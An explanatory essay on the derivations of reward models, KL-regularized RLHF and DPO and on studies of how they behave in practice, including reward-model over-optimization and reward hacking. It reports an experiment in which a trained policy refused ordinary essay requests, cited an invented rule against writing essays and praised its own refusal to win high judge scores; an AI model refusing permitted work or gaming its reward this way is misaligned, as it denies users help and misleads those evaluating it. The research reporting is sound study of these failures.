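# Gaps between the derivations of preference optimization algorithms and their observed behavior

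## How reward models, KL-regularized RLHF and DPO are derived

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training in which people, or other models standing in for them, compare pairs of responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model to favor the kind of response they preferred. The common algorithms have mathematical derivations, but they do not always behave as those derivations would lead one to expect. For example, in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained language models to prefer the answer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply, even though the quantity the algorithm minimizes went down as it should. Whether this result is surprising depends on what the mathematics guarantees and under which conditions.

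A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Pretraining on large amounts of text yields a model that continues documents, which is not the same as answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with Jeb Bush, John McCain and a string of unrelated dates. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gives a two-sentence answer and stops.

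That further training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimization comes next. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect comparisons between responses, use them to train a reward model that scores each response, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons with a single loss function and no separate reward model. The paper appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from the course that accompanies his book, people didn't find the data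 and settings that made DPO work until about the autumn of that year.

In what follows, x is a prompt and y is a response. The policy π(y|x) is the language model treated as a probability distribution over whole responses. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. The policy should not move too far from it.

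### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward-model loss

Comparisons are attractive as data because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. But a comparison is not a score, and something has to connect the two. The usual link is a statistical model that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing the strength as p_i = exp(r_i), where the score r_i may be any real number, and dividing top and bottom by exp(r_i) gives

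P(i beats j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 gives a probability of 2/3, and a lead of 3 gives about 95 percent.

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt therefore changes no prediction, and the constant cannot be determined from the data. The DPO derivation relies on this invariance. Under the model, odds also multiply along a chain of comparisons, so if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 4 to 1. The model cannot fit a group of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

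A reward model r_φ(x, y) is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra linear layer, which turns the network's final internal state into a single number. Its training data consist of prompts, each with a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these data by maximum likelihood means minimizing

L_RM = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y_c) − r_φ(x, y_r) ) ]

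with the average running over the dataset. A pair with equal scores contributes ln 2 ≈ 0.693 to the loss. If the chosen response leads by 3, the contribution falls to about 0.05, and if it trails by 3, the contribution is about 3.05, so pairs in the wrong order dominate. The loss on a single pair keeps falling for as long as the gap grows. What keeps the gap finite is disagreement among the labels, or the end of training. Lambert notes that the most common practice is to make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

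### The KL-regularized objective and its optimum

Once there is a reward r(x, y), the simplest thing to do would be to look for the policy with the highest expected reward. RLHF subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference model and maximizes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with prompts drawn from a dataset and responses drawn from π. The divergence in the penalty is, for a given prompt,

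KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The coefficient β > 0 controls how strongly it is penalized. With the trained policy as the first argument, this is the reverse KL; swapping the arguments gives the forward KL, which behaves differently. The reverse KL weights each log-ratio by the policy's own probability, so it becomes very large if the policy often produces responses that the reference model almost never produces, but stays much smaller if the policy only drops some of the reference model's responses.

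Rafailov and colleagues give two standard reasons for the KL penalty. First, the reward model was trained only on responses like those the reference model produces, so its scores are less reliable on other responses. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since a policy that maximized reward alone could collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

The maximum of J has a closed form, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work. Take one prompt at a time and leave x out of the notation. The penalty is itself an average over responses drawn from π, so it can go inside the expectation:

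J(π) = E_π[ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization, and writing r/β as log exp(r/β) merges the two terms into one logarithm. The task is now to minimize

E_π[ log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the expression in the denominator were a probability distribution. It is not one, because it does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that. Call the sum Z, the partition function, and the resulting distribution π*:

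Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimize then equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, minimizing this quantity means minimizing the KL divergence. By Gibbs' inequality, the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimal policy.

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A large β keeps the policy near the reference model, and as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever the reward.

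### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rewards (ln 2, 0, 0), and let β = 1. The exponential factors are 2, 1 and 1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives (1.0, 0.3, 0.2), which sums to Z = 1.5, and dividing by Z gives π* = (0.667, 0.2, 0.133). The second and third responses have equal rewards, so they keep their reference ratio of 3 to 2. The first response beats the second with probability σ(ln 2) = 2/3.

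The table sets this policy against the two obvious alternatives, making no change and always giving the first response.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL to reference | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 |
| Optimum (0.667, 0.2, 0.133) | 0.462 | 0.057 | 0.405 |
| First response only (1, 0, 0) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Always giving the best response earns twice the reference model's reward, but the KL penalty cancels all of it. With β = 0.5, the factor for the first response is 4 instead of 2, and the optimum moves to (0.8, 0.12, 0.08). With β = 2, the optimum is closer to the reference model, at about (0.586, 0.249, 0.166).

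With three responses, you can do this by hand. For a language model, the formula is still exact but nearly useless for calculation, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token responses.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The step that makes DPO possible is to read the formula for π* backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

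r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

If someone handed over the optimal policy, one could recover the reward from it, except for the term with Z. That term is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between responses to the same prompt. In the difference r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) it drops out:

P(y_1 beats y_2 | x) = σ( β log( π*(y_1|x) / π_ref(y_1|x) ) − β log( π*(y_2|x) / π_ref(y_2|x) ) )

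In the three-response example, the log-ratios are ln(0.667/0.5) ≈ 0.288 for the first response and ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ −0.405 for the second. Both are lower than the true rewards by log Z = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, so their difference is still ln 2 and the predicted probability is still 2/3.

Nobody has the optimal policy in advance, so Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy π_θ in its place and fit it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model:

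L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) ) ]

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by β log(π_θ/π_ref). This quantity is the model's implicit reward, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Computing the loss requires only the log-probabilities of two existing responses under two models, so training involves no sampling and no sum over all responses.

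Rafailov and colleagues prove that scores of this form are, in principle, as flexible as scores from a separate reward model. If β is positive and the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, each reward function has a policy whose implicit reward equals it up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such a shift affects neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

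The gradient shows what a training step does to the parameters θ. Write r̂ for the implicit reward. For one pair, a step of gradient descent moves θ in the direction

β σ( r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c) ) [ ∇ log π_θ(y_c|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_r|x) ]

The bracket is the direction that increases the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Before multiplication by β, the factor in front lies between 0 and 1, and it is largest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so all implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 1/2 for every pair. It shrinks as the implicit reward comes to rank the pairs correctly. Rafailov and colleagues regard this weighting as important. When they tried a simpler objective that raised the log-probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without the weighting, a model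 meant to summarize forum posts repeated the word "when" over and over.

The value of β determines how far the policy must move from the reference model to express a given preference. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarization task. With β = 0.1, a predicted preference probability of 2/3 requires a difference of 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.9 between the two log-ratios. The policy's odds of producing the preferred response rather than the other must therefore be 2^10 = 1,024 times the reference model's. Spread over responses of a few hundred tokens, this large shift requires only a small average change per token.

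The DPO loss can also have more than one minimizer. Suppose the data for the three-response example contain only comparisons between the first and second responses, and people choose the first response two-thirds of the time. With β = 1, the loss is then at its minimum for every policy that doubles the odds of the first response against the second, relative to the reference policy. Both the optimum (0.667, 0.2, 0.133) and the policy (0.333, 0.1, 0.567) do this, although the latter reduces the first response's probability by a third from its reference value and almost triples that of the third response. Comparisons with the third response would distinguish the two policies. The first response should beat the third 67 percent of the time, but would do so only 19 percent of the time under the second policy's implicit reward.

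### Policy gradients, PPO, GRPO and RLVR

Developers who keep a separate reward model have to maximize J another way. Sampling a response is a series of discrete choices, so they cannot differentiate the reward through the sampled text. Policy-gradient methods instead use the fact that the gradient of the expected reward equals the expectation of R(y) ∇ log π_θ(y|x), where R(y) is the reward of a sampled response. The algorithm samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. REINFORCE is the simplest of these methods. Subtracting a baseline from the scores makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value, and the score minus the baseline is called the advantage. In the three-response example, if the baseline is the average reward under the reference model, 0.347, the first response has an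 advantage of +0.347 and the other two have −0.347, so the update raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the others. The standard way to include the penalty is to subtract β log(π_θ/π_ref) from the reward of each sampled response.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm most closely associated with RLHF. It takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples, which reduces the amount of sampling needed, but the policy soon differs from the one that produced the batch. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token with the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one, and it limits the size of the change by maximizing min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where A is the advantage and ε is a small constant. A token's gradient is zero if its advantage is positive and its ratio is above 1 + ε, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio is below 1 − ε. The baseline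 comes from a value network, another large model that predicts the remaining reward at each token. A PPO run therefore involves four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, does not use the value network. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Every token of a response receives the same advantage. If all four succeed or all four fail, their rewards are equal and every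 advantage is zero. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, but in its standard form, as Lambert describes it, the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks responses, so it does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption. The program can return 1 or 0 by checking a response against the known answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on code. The optimizer can be PPO, GRPO or a related algorithm. Lambert describes a cycle of sampling several answers to many questions, taking gradient steps toward the correct ones, and returning to the same questions, in some cases for hundreds or thousands of passes. DeepSeek's R1 and other reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, get much of their ability from this kind of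 training.

### What the derivation assumes

Rafailov and colleagues derive π* for "a general non-parametric policy class", in which a policy can assign any probabilities to the responses to each prompt. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call such a class tabular because it is equivalent to a table with a separate entry for every pair of prompt and response. A real language model has far fewer parameters than such a table has entries. The claim that RLHF and DPO both arrive at π* depends on five assumptions, one of which is that the policy class is tabular.

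1. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they do not, no reward function reproduces people's choices, and both methods fit a compromise.
2. The policy class can express any distribution over responses. If it cannot, π* may be out of reach, and RLHF and DPO may settle on different substitutes.
3. The comparisons cover all relevant responses. Where they do not, probability can move to responses that nobody judged.
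4. The optimization is exact. In practice training stops after a limited number of steps, and the result depends on the path it took.
5. In RLHF, the KL term has the correct gradient. Training code estimates this term from samples, and an estimate with the right average value can still have the wrong gradient.

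## Reward models: prediction accuracy, over-optimization and the KL penalty

The formula for the optimal policy π* holds for any reward function, including a wrong one. In practice, developers use a learned reward, but they want the trained policy to give responses that people would judge to be good. They assume that a reward model that predicts people's comparisons well will also train a good policy, and that the KL penalty keeps the policy in a region where the reward model's errors are small. Experiments only partly support each assumption.

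### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher. RewardBench (2024) was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

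*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test than the original RewardBench and checks it against two uses of a reward model. The test has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with four responses, only one of which is correct, so guessing scores 25 percent. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on this test than on the original.

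The first use was best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models on 16 responses per prompt. Each model's average result across seven sets of tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with its benchmark score.

The second use was PPO training with 17 reward models, each run starting from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model that averages 54.1 on nine tasks. DPO on the same preference data raises that average to 60.3. PPO reached about the same level with any well-matched reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, so higher accuracy within that range made little difference. Below that range, weaker reward models produced weaker policies.

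Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues had built these from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tülu model, although both descend from the same pretrained model. Reward models whose training prompts differed from the PPO prompts also did worse. A lower KL coefficient (0.0325 instead of 0.05) did not close the gap, and other benchmarks were no better at predicting it. The results may also overstate how well the reward models would do in a real training run, because Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint over several settings, so a run that peaked early and then got worse would look as good as a stable one.

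Reward models are usually trained for a single pass over the data, but in the same experiments Malik and colleagues trained eight of their eighteen best models for two passes.

### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Accuracy and best-of-N sampling depend only on the order of the reward model's scores, but a policy gradient also depends on the size of the differences between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the consequences, focusing on reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over responses that the current policy would produce to a prompt. It is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce.

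For example, suppose a policy gives responses A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and almost zero, and the true ranking from best to worst is A, B, C, D. One reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −1. It orders all six pairs correctly, but almost all of its range is the gap between D, which the policy almost never gives, and the other three. Its reward variance under the policy is about 0.00006. Another reward model scores them 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.8. It gets three of the six pairs wrong, but its reward variance is 0.19.

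If each response has its own parameter, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to A's parameter is

π(A) ( r(A) − E_π[r] )

This is 0.5 × (0.02 − 0.013) = 0.0035 for the accurate model and 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2 for the inaccurate one. At the start of training, the inaccurate model, which is right only half the time, raises the best response 57 times as fast as the accurate one.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version. For any policy that generates text token by token, the time until the expected reward has risen by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

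( average reward variance at the start )^(−1/3)

and this holds for the true reward as well as the learned one. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the lower bound on the time is 10 times larger. A small gradient alone would not be enough for the proof, since it could grow quickly once training got going. They show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the policy stays in the flat region for a long time.

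They also prove that, for tabular policies, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by an amount that an almost completely inaccurate one achieves quickly. They prove for the same policies that the better of two reward models for one initial policy can be the worse for another, because each model separates responses that only one of the initial policies is likely to produce. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results with reward models from another lineage, though such models may also be less accurate on the policy's own responses.

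The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward and relabeled the UltraFeedback preference dataset with it. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of the dataset's responses and responses from the initial policy, a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They made a sixth reward by compressing the differences between the true reward's values while keeping their order, and normalized all rewards to a common scale. The table gives the values for three of the mixtures, the compressed reward and the true reward.

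| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Policy-gradient training with the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training with a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, accuracy on the dataset's responses had a correlation of −0.51, and a combination of the two had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations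 come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but to raise the true reward slowly. They note that the sign of the accuracy correlation can change with the choice of models.

Razin and colleagues also tested GRPO and report that the implications of the theory hold for it, even though GRPO normalizes rewards within a group, which enlarges small differences and might be expected to avoid the problem.

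High reward variance is not sufficient either. In a second set of experiments with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every initial policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in the reward being optimized, but the true reward didn't rise to match. Accuracy matters more the longer training runs. In the first set of experiments, the true reward leveled off sooner when training used learned rewards than when it used the true reward directly, and it sometimes fell.

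### Over-optimization and its curves

That decline is over-optimization. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 series. Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. On these labels they trained smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score.

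The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. They take the root because KL behaves like a squared distance. With the initial policy's gold score set to zero, the curves that fit best were

R(d) = d ( a − b d ) for best-of-n sampling

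R(d) = d ( a − b log d ) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are positive constants that differ between the two methods. The constant a describes the early gain and b the eventual loss. For best-of-n sampling, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b). The whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b times d, and the gain is gone at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not trust it very near the starting point.

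Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy has the closed form log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. By this KL formula, the best-of-16 sampling in the RewardBench 2 experiments moves only 1.8 nats from the original policy. Reinforcement learning usually moves much further, so it is a harder test of a reward model.

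Larger proxies had smaller values of b, while the value of a stayed nearly constant in reinforcement learning. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy score would also appear in the gold score, which would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout that data, a policy that learned to write ever longer answers would keep gaining proxy reward after the extra length had stopped helping.

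They fitted these curves to experiments and did not derive them from a theory. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often takes the proxy as given, without asking how its training data limit how much optimization is useful. Its model has separate budgets for preference data and for divergence from the initial policy. Accurate scaling laws remain a goal of that work.

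### What the KL penalty did in these experiments

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their runs. When they added it and varied its coefficient, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL. This agrees with the derivation, since π* has the highest learned reward of all policies at its distance from the reference model. But the gold score at a given KL did not measurably change. With the penalty, the run settled at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL, an effect they compare to early stopping. They warn that the result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's clipping also limits each update, so even the runs without a penalty had some constraint on the policy.

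Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with newer models and GRPO. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that scored responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores, then used them as judges to train three policies. With judges that gave a score directly, the policies ended up scoring very high with the training judge and low with the gold standard. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving its responses. With larger judges, it happened later and the gold-standard score reached a higher peak first.

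Liu and colleagues tested the KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge and a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B, using penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. The reward hacking was similar in every case. This result applies only to the range they tried, because a large enough weight would prevent reward hacking by keeping the policy close to the reference model. It also comes from one judge and one policy, and training code may compute the penalty with an estimator whose gradient is wrong. Still, two studies more than three years apart, with different algorithms and models, found that the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score.

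With judges that reasoned before scoring, however, the policies' gold scores kept rising, provided Liu and colleagues had first trained the judges to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning. Reading the responses revealed over-optimization that the score curves had not shown. One policy refused an ordinary request for an essay, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 examples the experimenters inspected. The gold standard gave such responses high scores. The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares responses in the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy scored 89.6 percent there, above several much stronger models.

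A gold model is therefore only a better proxy for what people want, so a rising gold score does not rule out over-optimization. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their setup, which leaves out any mismatch between the labels and people's actual preferences.

The judges' agreement with the gold standard did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly reached 87.8. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9, and policies trained with it got high gold scores. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that was not trained on the gold standard's reasoning reached 86.0, but policies trained with it showed the usual decline.

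### When the reward's errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the KL penalty's ability to limit the damage from reward errors depends on how often extreme errors occur. They write the learned reward for a response as U = V + X, where V is the response's true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

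Suppose the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model. Take a high threshold t and change the policy so that it produces responses with rewards above t with probability c/t, and otherwise behaves as before. The average reward rises by at least about c, because an event with probability c/t now brings in at least t. For large t the cost is approximately

KL ≈ (c/t) log( (c/t) / P_ref(U > t) )

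If the tail is heavy, one can choose thresholds t along which this KL divergence goes to zero. For example, with P_ref(U > t) = 1/t² and c = 10, the KL is about 0.08 nats at t = 1,000 and about 0.00015 nats at t = 1,000,000, while the average reward rises by at least about 10 in both cases. With an exponential tail, P_ref(U > t) = exp(−t), the same gain at t = 1,000 requires a KL of about 10 nats, and raising the threshold does not reduce it.

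So there are policies with an arbitrarily high reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If the true utility is light-tailed, a tiny KL allows only a tiny change in its average, and such a policy is no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The argument holds for any β. In the derivation of π*, the sum Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β), which is infinite for every β when the reward is heavy-tailed, so the optimal policy in the formula does not exist.

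Kwa and colleagues prove, however, that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without bound as β goes to zero.

It is less clear how much of this applies to actual language models. A model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded and, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. The argument matters only if the rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy can reach. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. The one ambiguous result came from random tokens, which a language model would rarely write.

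They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but its log-probability under the language model was about −1,340. Generating it one percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

The theorem also shows only that bad policies with high rewards exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL both become very large, in which case the true utility might rise too. A bounded reward prevents the catastrophe, and the judge scores in the experiments by Liu and colleagues were bounded between 0 and 9, so the reward hacking they saw must have had another cause. One possible cause is that the error and the true quality are not independent. The encouraging theorem assumes they are, but Kwa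 and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice. When a response gets a high score because of its length or a flattering note about itself, the error can rise as the true quality falls.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO could still over-optimize even though it trains no separate reward model, because its implicit reward comes from the same kind of limited comparisons and the policy can move further from the reference model with more training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) examines DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

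The experimenters had no proxy score to plot, so they used GPT-4 as the judge and measured how often it preferred the policy's responses to those in the dataset. The win rates followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b log d). Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL. The experimenters found the good fit somewhat surprising, since the DPO loss doesn't involve optimizing a proxy by sampling.

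Length is an obvious possible cause of the over-optimization, because people and judges often favor longer answers. Correcting for length in the loss changed the win rate obtainable at a given KL, but it did not fix the over-optimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length. These results depend on GPT-4's judgment, which has weaknesses. However, a judge that favors length would tend to hide any decline in quality that came with longer answers, so this bias is unlikely to have produced the falling curves.

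DPO also does not directly constrain the KL, because its loss has no term for responses outside the dataset. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* therefore measures the KL after training.

### What defenders expect of the penalty

None of these experiments tests every purpose of the KL penalty. Razin and colleagues say the penalty is used in the hope of preserving abilities that the model acquired in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The gold scores in Gao's experiments measured the quality of responses to instructions, so a policy could lose other abilities, or produce less varied responses, without changing its gold score. Maintaining variety is one of the two reasons that the original DPO paper gives for the penalty.

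The KL penalty is also useful as a form of early stopping, because training with it tends to settle at some distance from the reference model. Without it, someone has to notice that quality has peaked and end the run, which is difficult when the only score available at every step is the reward model's, which keeps rising. However, choosing the penalty coefficient β also requires an independent measure of quality.

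A more ambitious defense treats the penalty as part of the goal. Gao and colleagues mention it as a possible explanation of why larger policies did not over-optimize more, and credit it to Korbak, Perez and Buckley. In the formula for π*, the reference model can be read as a prior over good responses and the exponential factor as evidence. RLHF is then a form of Bayesian inference, and β sets how much weight the evidence gets. If one response's reward exceeds another's by β, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e, about 2.7. On this view, a policy trained without the penalty would be wrong even if the reward were perfect, because it would ignore the prior. But the inference gives the reward the same weight for every response, including responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the evidence is weakest.

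## When DPO and RLHF have the same solution, and when they do not

According to the derivation, DPO and RLHF reach the same policy from the same comparisons if each method solves its optimization problem exactly. This holds even if people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, because both methods fit the comparisons with the same loss. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that the two optima coincide more generally than Rafailov and colleagues had shown. But the optima can differ if the comparisons leave out some responses, if the labels are nearly unanimous, or if the model cannot express the optimal policy.

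### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose again that people compare only the first two responses in the background example. Every policy that doubles the reference odds of the first response against the second then minimizes the DPO loss. One such policy is (0.10, 0.03, 0.87). With the true rewards, the RLHF objective J is −0.98 for this policy and 0.405 for the RLHF optimum, (0.667, 0.2, 0.133).

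These comparisons don't give a reward model any information about the third response either. If the reward model scored that response 3.08 above the first, RLHF would also produce (0.10, 0.03, 0.87). When the policy is tabular and the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, every minimizer of the DPO loss is the RLHF optimum for some reward model that fits the comparisons equally well.

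RLHF has one safeguard because a real reward model's scores stay within some range. If the range has width w, the optimal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by at most exp(w/β). With scores between 0 and ln 2 and β = 1, the third response's probability could at most double. This limit may be too loose to matter at the values of β used in practice, because with w = 3 and β = 0.1 the factor is e^30, or about 10 trillion.

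Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a starker example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. The reference model produces two responses with probability 0.5 each and never produces a third. The dataset has one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. If a and b are the policy's probabilities for these two responses, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which reaches its minimum whenever b is zero and a is not. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimizes the loss, even though it gives the third response a probability of 0.9. RLHF cannot find this policy, because π* gives zero probability to any response that the reference model never produces. The RLHF solution is (1, 0, 0). Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies RLHF can find are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss.

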